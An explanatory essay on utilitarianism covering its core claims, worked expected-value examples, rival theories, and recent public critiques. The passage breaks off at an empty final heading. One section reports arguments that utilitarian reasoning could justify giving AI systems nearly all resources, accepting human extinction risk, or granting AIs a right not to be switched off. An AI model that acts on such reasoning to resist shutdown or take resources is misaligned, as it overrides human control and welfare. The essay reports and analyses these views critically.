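# Utilitarianism in public debate: what the theory says, the arguments for and against it, and how they are tested

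## What utilitarianism claims

Utilitarianism is a theory of right and wrong which holds that the right act is the one with the highest expected total of well-being, counting everyone's equally. Well-being means how well a life goes for the person living it. Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BCE, combined impartial concern with the aim of producing as much good as possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*. The systematic theory dates from late eighteenth-century England, where its founders wanted it mainly as a tool for reforming the law.

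Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) thought English law consisted of inherited rules that nobody had checked against their effects. He proposed that a law was good if it made people happier on the whole and bad if it made them less happy. *Utilitarianism* (Drake, 2024) describes some of the conclusions he reached, which startled his contemporaries: criminals should suffer only as far as their suffering deters something worse, the law should protect animals from mistreatment, and women should vote. Bentham's godson John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), a philosopher and member of Parliament, brought the theory to a wide public in a book of about seventy pages. He also used the theory to argue for free speech and women's suffrage, and credited his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, with as large a share in his published work as his own. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), a Cambridge philosopher, gave the theory its most careful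 early statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He is the source of the often-repeated idea that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's.

### The four claims

Philosophers usually divide utilitarianism into separate claims before they argue about it. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, divides the classical version into three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven, most of which a person could accept while rejecting others. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2024) list four in the chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* of *An Introduction to Utilitarianism*, a textbook sympathetic to the theory. The division into four is useful because each claim has a well-known opponent who can accept the other three.

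Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. On this view, breaking a promise is usually wrong because of its effects, such as disappointment and lost trust, and the fact that someone made the promise carries no weight of its own. Some opponents believe in constraints. A constraint is a ban on an act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would prevent more such acts. These opponents can agree with utilitarians about which outcome is best and still hold that some ways of bringing it about are wrong. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that some believers in constraints treat them as absolute, while others allow breaking them if nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

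Utilitarians also hold that only the well-being in an outcome makes it good or bad, a view called welfarism. A forest, a discovery or a fair distribution of income matters only so far as it makes some life go better. Suppose everyone in one world has a well-being of 10, while in another world half the people have 10 and half have 14. Nobody is worse off in the second world and half are better off, so a welfarist who adds up well-being judges it better. Someone who values equality for its own sake would count the inequality as bad, even though it harms no one, and weigh that against the gain. Utilitarians have a reason to favour equal shares of *money*, because a given sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but they give equality no value in itself.

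Utilitarianism also includes the claim that everyone's well-being counts equally, whatever their nationality or sex, and on most versions whatever their species. Egoists reject this and hold that the right act for any person is the one with the best outcome for that person. An egoist can still judge acts only by their outcomes, judge outcomes only by well-being, and add up the gains and losses within their own life. Whether a consequentialist theory is unselfish therefore depends on whose well-being counts in it.

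The remaining claim, aggregation, is that gains and losses to different people add up to an overall verdict, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. A maximin theorist doesn't add up gains and losses, but prefers the outcome in which the worst-off person fares best. She treats everybody alike in the sense that it doesn't matter to her who the worst-off person is. Some would say that she also abandons equal counting, since benefits to anyone better off count for nothing. *Types of Utilitarianism* classifies a milder relative of her view, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, as a rejection of the utilitarian's kind of impartiality. Whether these views count people equally depends on whether "equally" means that nobody counts for more because of who they are, or that a unit of well-being has the same value wherever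 it falls. Utilitarians accept both principles.

### The formula

Together the claims yield a formula. For each act open to you, list the possible outcomes. For each outcome, add up the well-being of everyone in it, multiply the total by the probability of that outcome if you perform the act, and sum the results. The right act is the one with the highest figure, its expected value:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times \sum_{i} w_i(o)$$

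Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $a$, and $w_i(o)$ is the well-being of person $i$ in that outcome. Suppose the only choice is between a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50 per cent chance of saving 150. If the lives are alike, the first option has the higher expected value, because it saves an expected 100 lives and the second saves an expected 75.

A smaller case shows where the four opponents disagree with utilitarianism. Ana, Ben and Cora farm neighbouring plots and pay into a common fund, which Ana keeps. The money will pay for either a repair to their old pump, which is sure to work, or a new well, which has a 60 per cent chance of striking water. The drilling rig would have to cross Cora's orchard and would damage it. The well-being figures are invented.

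| Act | Outcome | Probability | Ana | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Pump works | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Drill | Water | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Drill | No water | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Drilling has an expected value of 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 8 = 17.6, and repairing has 15, so the utilitarian drills. She would repair instead if the chance of water fell below about 44 per cent.

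The maximin theorist repairs the pump whatever the odds, because Cora ends up at 4 or 2 if Ana drills, while nobody falls below 5 if she doesn't. Someone who values equality might subtract from each total the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person, which lowers drilling to 13.6 and leaves repair at 15. Subtracting only half the gap puts drilling ahead again, at 15.6. If Ana were an egoist, she would drill, since she can expect 7.2 for herself instead of 5. If Cora were an egoist and controlled the money, she would repair the pump. And if Cora refuses to let the rig onto her land, someone who believes in constraints may say that her refusal is enough to rule out drilling. The utilitarian also takes her refusal seriously, but only through its effects, such as those on her anger and the neighbours' trust in one another, which must be included in the table.

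The numbers in the formula are meaningful only if well-being can be compared between people, which is contested. Cora's choices may reveal which of two things she prefers, but not whether her preference is stronger than Ben's. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all have been criticized. Still, people make rough comparisons of this kind whenever they decide which of two friends needs them more. The table also covers only cases where the same people exist whatever Ana does. When an act affects how many people will ever live, utilitarians disagree about whether to sum well-being or average it.

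The formula also makes an action's rightness depend on its expected results, whereas the classical utilitarians, on a common reading, judged actions by their actual results. If Alice buys a stranded teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes in a freak accident, killing him, she acted wrongly by the actual-results standard, though nobody should blame her. By the expected-results standard, she acted rightly and had terrible luck. Chappell and his co-authors regard the dispute as largely verbal, because the first standard identifies what a fully informed onlooker would have wanted and the second identifies what it made sense to do on the evidence. The expected-results standard is more useful for assessing choices because people have only the evidence to go on when they decide.

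### Acts and rules

Act utilitarianism applies the formula to each act individually. Rule utilitarians instead hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them.

Act and rule utilitarianism can give different answers in exceptional cases. Saving drowning people is an excellent rule, but suppose, as Drake does, that the drowning man is a murderous dictator whose death would free a nation from terrible suffering. An act utilitarian leaves him in the water if that has the best expected total. A rule utilitarian who keeps to the simple rule pulls him out, which J. J. C. Smart, an Australian act utilitarian, called "rule worship". If she instead adds an exception for dictators, and then another for the next awkward case, her view begins to turn into the act utilitarianism she meant to replace.

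Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule consequentialism, the broader version of the view, replies that his argument rests on the theory's ability to justify moral rules people already find plausible, which he thinks it does impartially and better than its rivals. It does not start from a commitment to making outcomes as good as possible. The reply is coherent, but on the definition above, his view is no longer consequentialist, because it makes an act's rightness depend on its fit with a rule. An act utilitarian can still recommend living by firm rules as the likeliest way to good results, while denying that the rules are what makes acts right.

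### What well-being is

So far well-being has been a blank for some further theory to fill. Three kinds of theory compete for the place.

Bentham and Mill were hedonists, who held that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Bentham measured a pleasure by features such as its intensity and duration, and thought its source irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates an odd consequence of this view with an oyster that feels one faint, steady pleasure. If the oyster lives long enough, its life must eventually be better than a rich human life of eighty years. Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by holding that some pleasures, chiefly those of the intellect and the deeper emotions, are superior in kind to others. Critics reply that whatever makes them superior must be something other than pleasantness.

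Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. Economists favored this account because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. One objection is that people can want strange things. The American political philosopher John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass, and many readers doubt that doing so would be best for her.

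According to objective-list theories, several goods, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a person's life whatever her attitude to them. These theories explain why counting blades of grass seems a waste. They also imply that a person may gain from knowledge she does not care about, which many find hard to believe.

Utilitarianism does not depend on any one of the three accounts of well-being. As Drake points out, every moral theory that gives weight to how people's lives go needs some such account, so a successful objection to hedonism refutes hedonistic utilitarianism but not the other versions.

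### The main rivals

People arguing about a law tend to appeal either to what is fair to the parties or to what will have the best results. Solum (2026) introduces this distinction to first-year law students in *Legal Theory Lexicon*. Utilitarianism is based on results. Deontology, its chief rival, is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the better outcome.

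Deontologists can care about outcomes, and many think that doing more good is a reason to choose one permitted act over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) credits deontological views with matching widely shared judgements, such as that one may not kill an innocent person to benefit others. These views also leave people free to give special care to their families and projects, and they make room for heroism, which is doing more good than duty requires. They also explain why a particular person has standing to complain, as Cora would if Ana wronged her by sending the rig across the orchard.

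Deontologists disagree about where the bans come from. Some say they come from each person's duty to keep their own conduct free of certain evils, whatever other people do. Others say they come from the victim's right not to have her body or labour used as a means without her consent. Both camps trace their view to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that only a good will is good without qualification and that one must never treat people merely as means.

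Virtue ethics starts from character. Its early sources include Aristotle in Greece and Confucius in China, and it returned to English-speaking philosophy in the late 1950s after long neglect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares it with utilitarianism and deontology using the case of a person in need whom one plainly ought to help. A utilitarian would help because it increases well-being, a deontologist because a rule requires it, such as the rule to treat others as we want them to treat us, and a virtue ethicist because it is kind. All three can value kindness, but consequentialists define a virtue as a trait with good effects, while virtue ethicists treat virtue as basic and use it to explain other moral ideas. Linda Zagzebski, for instance, defines a wrong act roughly as one that a person of practical wisdom would characteristically not do. Practical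 wisdom means knowing which features of a situation matter and how to act on them. It usually takes experience to acquire, and virtue ethicists do not expect a formula to replace it.

### Invented cases and intuitions

Much of the debate about these theories relies on thought experiments, imaginary cases in which the author fixes most of the details so that only one feature can make the difference. The best known in the debate about well-being is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while in reality you did nothing. You would not know that you were inside it, and it would never break down, so fear of a malfunction is no reason to refuse. The machine guarantees pleasure and takes away only contact with the real world, so if plugging in still seems a mistake, well-being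 seems to be more than pleasure.

In philosophy, an intuition is a judgement that seems true on consideration, without being inferred from a theory, rather than a hunch. Someone who thinks the case over and finds that plugging into the machine would be a mistake has an intuition, which can count for or against theories. If she instead rejects the machine because her theory says that achievement is part of well-being, she is applying the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any account of well-being must rest on intuitions somewhere, even one that draws on empirical evidence.

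Intuitions can also be wrong, and the hedonist's strongest reply to Nozick relies on this. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in friends, work and games and believe that these things matter for their own sake. So the belief that real achievement is valuable in itself might be useful even if it is false. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, a philosopher may give up either one. The usual method, called reflective equilibrium, is to adjust each to the other until they fit together.

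## What the popular picture of utilitarianism leaves out

Utilitarians have complained of misreadings for almost as long as their theory has had a name. John Stuart Mill spent much of the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) answering charges that he thought came from ignorance of the theory. He began with people who knew only the sound of the word "utilitarian" and used it for whatever is plain and useful rather than pleasant, as people still do when they call an office block utilitarian. Other critics, and sometimes the same ones, accused the theory of caring only about pleasure. This was closer to the truth, since Bentham and his followers meant by utility pleasure and freedom from pain, but these critics usually had only the baser pleasures in mind.

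### Mill's replies

Some critics said that a theory with no higher aim than pleasure was fit only for pigs. The followers of Epicurus, who taught in ancient Greece that pleasure is the good, had met the same insult. Mill repeated their answer that the critics are the ones who degrade humanity, because they suppose that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. A life of food and sleep would leave out most of what a human being can enjoy, so a hedonist has good reason to call it a poor one. To rank pleasures, Mill proposed asking people who know both kinds and following the majority where they disagree. He had no doubt that they would choose the life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brought more discontent.

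Mill's test for ranking pleasures, which relies on the preferences of people who know both kinds, is hard to disprove with counterexamples. When such a person keeps choosing drink over reading, Mill answers either that he is weak-willed or that he has lost his capacity for the higher pleasure through neglect and so no longer counts as a competent judge. Mill also said that the theory could do without the ranking, because its standard is the happiness of everyone together, not the agent's own, and a noble character certainly makes other people happier.

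Some critics charged that utilitarians are cold and look only at consequences, ignoring the character behind an act. Mill replied that judging an act is different from judging a person, and that no moral standard makes an act right because a kind man did it. (Virtue ethicists come closest, but even they usually ask what a wise person would characteristically do, not who did the act.) He conceded that some utilitarians had trained their moral feelings and neglected their sympathies, but added that moralists of every school do the same. Other critics thought the standard too high, since nobody can always act for the sake of society. Mill answered that the standard determines which acts are right, not what motives people must have. Someone who saves a drowning man in hope of a reward still does the right thing, and most good acts are meant to help particular people. He thought only one person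 in a thousand ever has the chance to benefit the public on a large scale. That estimate is now out of date, because anyone with spare income can help strangers on another continent, and this has strengthened the objection that utilitarianism demands too much.

Critics also dismissed utility as expediency, the opposite of principle. Mill pointed out that "expedient" in this sense usually means good for the agent, as when a minister sacrifices his country's interest to keep his post. Otherwise it means useful for some immediate purpose but in breach of a rule that is far more useful to keep. A convenient lie gets someone out of an awkward moment but slightly weakens the trust on which nearly all cooperation depends, so a utilitarian normally counts it as harmful. Mill allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal, and wanted people to define the limits of such exceptions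 in advance.

The usage he objected to is still current. Reason's *In ‘Widow's Bay’, the real monster is utilitarianism* (2026), about a television horror comedy, has a subheading that attributes the show's succubi and killer clowns to politicians "doing evil in the name of the greater good". If the politicians' schemes produce such monsters, a utilitarian condemns the schemes too, unless nobody could have foreseen the result. Utilitarians and believers in constraints disagree only when the evil act would have the best expected results.

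Another objection was that nobody has time to calculate the effects of an act on the general happiness before doing it. Mill replied that humanity has had its whole past to work them out. A man tempted to murder does not have to start working out whether murder makes people unhappy. Sailors rely on astronomy, but they go to sea with the almanac already calculated, and people can likewise follow rules about honesty and property while trying to improve them.

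Mill was less convincing in answering the charge that a utilitarian tempted to break a rule will treat his own case as an exception. He replied that every doctrine that recognizes conflicting considerations gives people excuses. This shows that other views share the defect, but not whether it is worse in a theory that allows an exception to any rule when the results are good enough. Critics revived the charge after the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known supporter of effective altruism, had run a fraud.

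### Effective altruism in the news

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how a given amount of time or money can do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. Many effective altruists later came to believe that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and some went to work on safety at the AI companies.

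In September 2026 leaders of those companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration criticized effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). One of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. On the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the *New Republic*, argued that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

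Columnists looking for the philosophy behind effective altruism found utilitarianism, and some treated the two as the same thing. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) quotes the usual definition of effective altruism, which is searching for the most useful ways to help other people and then acting on what one finds. A person can do that without believing that helping is the whole of morality, or that it is ever permissible to harm one person in order to help others more. For example, a Kantian can give a tenth of her income to malaria charities and still refuse to lie for them. People who aren't utilitarians can also object to a technology that might kill everybody, because they think killing is wrong. So showing that the movement's forecasts about AI are wrong, or that billionaires have used it as cover, is not yet an argument against utilitarianism. The two are still closely related,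 because a utilitarian has strong reasons to do most of what effective altruists recommend, and comparing causes by the good they do per dollar involves adding up benefits to different people.

### A sum without the victim

Ted Gioia, a music critic who studied philosophy at Oxford, gives a lurid version of the connection in *Why I Ran Away from Philosophy Because of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). He tells his newsletter's readers that anyone who put effective altruism into practice might sell his grandmother to sex traffickers. He reasons that she is old and has little pleasure left to come, while the traffickers could use her to give pleasure to many customers, and he leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

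The argument leaves out what would happen to the grandmother. Gioia counts the pleasure she would miss and omits the suffering she would undergo. For the sale to have a better result than leaving her alone, this would have to be true:

$$B > g + s + f + t$$

Here $B$ is the customers' total gain compared with what they would otherwise have done, $g$ is the good she would have enjoyed in her remaining years, $s$ is her suffering in captivity, $f$ is the grief of those who love her, and $t$ is the harm done by helping a trafficking business prosper and by making old people afraid of their families. The money can be left out of the sum because the traffickers gain what the customers pay.

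Suppose she has five years left, each worth 10 to her, so that $g$ is 50, and a thousand customers gain 0.1 each, so that $B$ is 100. On those two figures alone, the sale looks like a good idea. But if each customer also causes her 0.5 of suffering, a low guess, then $s$ is 500 and the sale does far more harm than good, even without counting the grief and the fear. Adding customers makes it worse, because each one gains 0.1 and causes her 0.5 of suffering. The sale could be justified only if customers gained more from her than she suffered from them, and Gioia gives no reason to believe that. He also says that effective altruists ignore the consequences of their acts today and think only of the long run. The formula covers every consequence, including today's, and the long run would include more trafficking.

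A better objection is close to the one he made. Utilitarians of Bentham's kind include the customers' pleasure in the sum, and many people think that pleasure of that sort should count for nothing. The arithmetic is also different in other cases. If a single harm entertained an enormous crowd all at once, the victim's suffering would stay fixed while the gains grew with the size of the crowd, and a utilitarian who counts such pleasures would need another reply.

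### The greatest number, wants and redistribution

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, is a more careful critic. He published *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* (Smith, 2026) on 22 September, amused that the national press had discovered effective altruism and was running headlines about a dangerous ideology. A blogger had prompted the essay by arguing that insects matter more than people in the aggregate, a view he himself described as a minority one even among utilitarians.

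Smith summarises utilitarianism as "the greatest good for the greatest number". This famous phrase is misleading because it names two things to maximise, and they can conflict. Suppose one policy gives 100 people a gain of 1 each, and another gives 10 people a gain of 20 each. The first helps more people, but a utilitarian chooses the second because it does twice as much good. The slogan also makes the theory sound like majority rule, as if 60 people could vote themselves a gain of 1 each even if the other 40 lost 10 each. A utilitarian opposes that policy because it does 340 more harm than good. Bentham used the phrase early in his career and later dropped its second half, largely for this reason.

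Smith objects that the slogan does not settle who gets to be happy and who has to be sad. He is right about both the slogan and the theory, because utilitarians give the distribution of well-being no weight of its own. His examples, a society run for the benefit of one insatiable man and a utopia that depends on the torture of one victim, are old and serious objections to aggregation.

Smith is on weaker ground when he derives the theory from economics. He writes that economists learn that people ought to get what they want, and that gross domestic product, at its simplest, measures how far they do. But satisfying wants is only one account of well-being, and hedonists and objective-list theorists reject it. GDP also measures only wants backed by money, so it registers a billionaire's wish for a second yacht but may not register a poor family's wish for a dentist. Smith's best example shows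 how far GDP can differ from a utilitarian measure of good. He imagines taking $1 billion from Elon Musk and giving $100,000 each to 10,000 working-class people. Musk would not notice, and the others could pay for health care or their children's education. The transfer itself would barely change GDP, but a utilitarian would judge that it did a great deal of good.

We can estimate how much by using a standard assumption in economics, that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. On Smith's figures, $1 billion is a thousandth of Musk's fortune, so losing it costs him about 0.001 units of well-being. Someone with $50,000 who receives $100,000 triples their wealth and gains about 1.1 units. Ten thousand such gains total about 11,000 units, roughly eleven million times Musk's loss. The true ratio depends on the assumption, and a utilitarian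 would also have to consider how people would behave if they expected the government to confiscate fortunes every year. Still, Smith is right about what the theory implies here, and people who think utilitarians favor the rich tend to overlook how much redistribution the theory supports.

### Death and the size of populations

According to Smith, utilitarians have trouble with death. Either a dead person has zero utility, because nothing matters to the dead, or death has a utility of negative infinity, because people will do anything to avoid it. A utilitarian can reject both as measures of how bad death is. Zero may be a fair figure for a dead person's well-being in each year after the death, but the loss is the difference between that and what the person would otherwise have had. If Ben dies at 40 and would have lived another 40 years with a well-being of 10 a year, he loses 400, and his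 friends' grief adds to the total loss. Negative infinity doesn't fit how people behave, since they drive cars and take dangerous jobs for higher pay. It would also give every act with the slightest chance of killing someone the same expected value, minus infinity, so nobody could rank one such act above another.

Smith then asks what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for a chance at utopia, which he considers the fundamental question about AI. Giving survival a finite value creates a problem here. Suppose total well-being is 1 in the present world, 10 in utopia and 0 after extinction. A gamble on utopia with extinction risk $p$ is then worth $10(1-p)$, so a utilitarian who had to choose once and for all between the gamble and the present world would accept any risk below 90 per cent. Most people would call that reckless. The acceptable risk is much lower if waiting is possible.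 Suppose that caution offers an 80 per cent chance of reaching utopia later without danger, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Caution is then worth 8.2, and the gamble is better only if the risk of extinction is below 18 per cent. So a utilitarian can be cautious about extinction, but her caution depends on the alternatives, and someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives at all will object that it shouldn't.

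Smith makes a mistake about population. He asks whether it is better to have a very large population on the edge of abject poverty or a small one in lavish comfort, and answers that they are equally good under "strict utilitarianism" because both contain the same total utility. But nothing in his description makes the totals equal. They depend on how many people there are and how well each one lives, as these invented figures show.

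| World | People | Well-being each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and rich | 1 billion | 80 | 80 billion |
| Large and poor | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion |
| Large and poorer | 10 billion | 5 | 50 billion |
| Large and wretched | 10 billion | −1 | −10 billion |
| Vast and poor | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

Only the second world ties with the rich one, and only for a utilitarian who adds up well-being. A utilitarian who averages it prefers the rich world to all the others. Smith adds that some people think it better to be poor than never to have existed, while others think life on the edge of starvation not worth living. They may simply disagree about whether such lives are worth 1 or −1 to the people living them, which is the figure in the third column.

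The last row poses the real difficulty. A utilitarian who adds up well-being must prefer the vast, poor world to the rich one, and many utilitarians find that as hard to accept as Smith does. Other theories do not obviously do better. Quiggin (2026) remarks in *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick* that John Rawls's theory of justice avoids the question and that virtue ethicists have little to offer on it, so most explicit debate about population takes place among consequentialists. Utilitarians reach embarrassing answers partly because they try to answer a question that many others leave alone.

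### Utilitarians and the welfare of AI systems

Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the circles that shaped the race to build superhuman AI and now attacks them, worries more about the influence of utilitarians than about the theory's errors. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade policymakers to grant moral standing to AI models, and that this will provide an "ethical" pretext for putting human needs second. Torres points to a "model welfare" research project at the AI company Anthropic, the company's ban on users who abuse its model Claude, and a philosopher there who warned that the company might be enslaving trillions of entities.

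Equal counting implies that if an AI system can suffer, its suffering matters, as Bentham held about animals. For a utilitarian to put humans second, several other things would have to be true. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers guest commentary that shares Torres's fear, sets out most of them. AI systems would have to be sentient, and the commentary concedes that there is no conclusive proof of this. They would also have to get more well-being than humans from the same resources, or be far more numerous. The utilitarian would have to believe that creating a new happy being is as good as giving the same happiness to one who already exists, as those who add up well-being across populations usually do. Finally, humans and AI systems would have to be in a conflict in which they could not both flourish.

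On that last condition, the commentary describes a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who imagine AI systems receiving 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the other 0.01 per cent. That share might be plenty for humanity, so the division would avoid the conflict if everyone could rely on it. The commentary replies that nobody controls events so precisely, and that some utilitarians, forced to choose between certain human survival and a chance of bliss on a cosmic scale, would risk extinction. If all the other conditions hold, a utilitarian who adds up well-being would have to take that risk whenever it offered the higher expected total. The commentary rejects utilitarianism on this point. It proposes that a person's concern for others should depend on how closely she is connected with them, and so openly gives up counting everyone equally.

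It is unclear whether many such people exist. The commentary cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about a tenth of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The estimate is his own guess, and the commentary acknowledges that possibly none of the influential staff it names want humans to die out.

The pretext Torres worries about would work whenever policymakers believed that AI systems were conscious, whether or not they were, and a company could use it even if nobody there was a utilitarian. A Kantian who became convinced that AI systems were rational agents would have to grant them rights, and a right not to be switched off might burden humans more than counting AI welfare in a utilitarian total. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find the difficulty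 in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. By Schwitzgebel's summary, all three writers endorse general principles that invite putting human interests far behind those of other beings, then play this down and recommend fairly conservative measures. Anyone who extends moral concern widely has to say how it weighs against concern for humans, and utilitarians give a definite answer, which gives critics something specific to object to.

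### Provocation and stereotypes

Utilitarians are partly responsible for their reputation. BioEdge's *‘Shit-stirring’ discredits utilitarianism, bioethicist argues* (2025) reports that Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand bioethicist and himself a utilitarian, complains that his colleagues like to make shocking proposals they have no intention of following. His examples are arguments that infanticide is sometimes permissible, and a 2012 paper by Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp which held that quarrelling parents have a duty to take "love drugs" for their children's sake. Agar thinks the habit makes people less willing to listen to utilitarians on subjects where they have something urgent to contribute, such as climate change.

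Shock is poor evidence of bad faith, however. Bentham sincerely held views on animal protection and votes for women that shocked his contemporaries. Agar's complaint is strongest against writers who announce a duty and then offer excuses for not acting on it. Nor do utilitarians deserve the blame for every shocking argument, though people now tend to call horrifying conclusions utilitarian whatever their premises. BioEdge's list of utilitarians who have defended infanticide includes Michael Tooley and Jeff McMahan, but neither argued from the greatest total of well-being. Tooley's case depended on what gives a being a right to life, and rights and liability are central to McMahan's work on the ethics of killing.

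Richard Chappell argues in *The struggle to replace philosophical stereotypes with substance* that readers make mistakes of this kind because they have limited time and assign a view to the nearest stereotype they already hold. Even academic referees, he says, attack positions that the author rejects in the paper under review. Once philosophers regard an objection as canonical, he writes, they keep associating it with the view and leave the replies unread. His example is the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. He believes he has answered it in print, but critics repeat it without mentioning his answer.

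He is an interested party, and his evidence is his own experience, not a survey of what people have read. An objection may also survive because the reply to it was weak. Readers who are unmoved by Mill's ranking of pleasures have often understood it fully. Gioia's example of the grandmother fits the diagnosis much better, because the definition of utilitarianism plainly counts her suffering. Smith's essay is a mixed case. The objections he takes from introductory courses are sound enough, and he goes wrong mainly where he restates the theory in his own words.

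Chappell applies the diagnosis beyond utilitarianism, and deontologists can make the same complaint. The standard objection to their view comes from a 1797 essay in which Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Critics still treat the case as decisive, although many of Kant's modern defenders think he misapplied his own principles, and many deontologists who draw little on Kant allow a constraint to be broken when enough is at stake. Critics also often say that deontologists do not care about consequences, which is false of most of them. A utilitarian who thinks the murderer case refutes deontology makes the same kind of mistake as Gioia.

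## A standard of right action is not a method of deciding

Mill's sailors, who go to sea with the almanac already calculated, illustrate a distinction that later utilitarians drew more sharply. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, as the expected-value formula does for a utilitarian. A decision procedure is the set of rules, habits and calculations a person uses to choose. A good criterion can make a bad procedure. For example, an investment is good if it makes money over the years, but people who trade every day on their own guesses about what will make money usually end up with less than people who buy a broad fund and hold it.

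Henry Sidgwick applied the point to motives in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argued that if experience shows that people produce more happiness when they act from love, loyalty or honesty than when they aim at everyone's happiness, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

A naive utilitarian ignores this advice and acts directly on her own rough estimate of the best outcome, without allowing for her errors and biases. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was not a utilitarian, collected reasons for utilitarians to reject this way of deciding. People lack the time to calculate, as Mill's critics complained, and they rarely have the information. Their own interests and affections distort the result. Someone who works out the right answer may still lack the will to act on it. If she makes a justified exception to a rule, it becomes a precedent for other people's unjustified ones. A moral code that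 asks too much of people also improves their behaviour less than a modest one.

Richard Chappell compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who aims straight at the target on a windy day and misses. A better archer aims to one side, and a master does so without thinking about it, but all of them are trying to hit the target. The wind stands for the predictable bias in our estimates of what will do most good. Unlike the archer, who sees where each arrow lands and learns how far to correct, someone who lies for the general good seldom finds out what would have happened if she had been honest. She has to rely on other people's experience to judge how far to correct, and much of that experience survives in ordinary moral rules.

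### How a careful person can be wrong nineteen times in twenty

An invented case shows how large the correction can be. Dana, a public health official, is considering a secret test of a risky vaccine on people who have not agreed to it. She expects the test to kill some of them and to save more, for a net gain of four lives. Suppose that such judgements are right one time in twenty, and that a wrong one costs a net ten lives. The expected result of acting on hers is then

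$$0.05 \times 4 - 0.95 \times 10 = -9.3$$

Dana should therefore expect to lose 9.3 lives by an act that she had expected to save four. She can conclude this without finding a mistake in her sums, because being one of the people who make such judgements is evidence enough. With these stakes, the test would be worth doing only if she were right more than 71 per cent of the time.

Even a competent person may be right only one time in twenty when they believe a harmful short cut would save lives, if good opportunities are rare. Suppose that officials like Dana face 1,000 situations in which a harmful short cut is open to them, and that it would really save lives in only 5. They recognise all 5. In the other 995, they correctly reject the short cut 900 times and wrongly believe in it 95 times. They have judged 905 of the 1,000 situations correctly, yet 95 of the 100 short cuts they believe in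 are mistakes.

By the same arithmetic, Dana could go ahead if two other officials with the same record independently approved her plan. The first, examining those 100 proposals without knowing anyone else's opinion, would approve the 5 good ones and about 9 of the bad. The second would approve the 5 good ones and about one of those 9. A proposal that all three approved would be right about 85 per cent of the time, and acting on it would save an expected 1.9 lives. This requires the three to make their mistakes independently, which members of a close circle seldom do. Secrecy is also a warning sign, because a person who has to hide her plan cannot have it checked.

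Even after the correction, someone can still justify an act by claiming a larger benefit. If the chance of success is one in twenty, an act that leads to ten deaths when it fails is still worth doing if it saves more than 190 lives when it succeeds. Utilitarians usually reply that claims of very large benefits are less reliable than claims of modest ones. That is plausible, but the reply works only if reliability falls faster than the claimed benefit rises, and nobody has shown that it always does.

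### Two-level and rule utilitarianism

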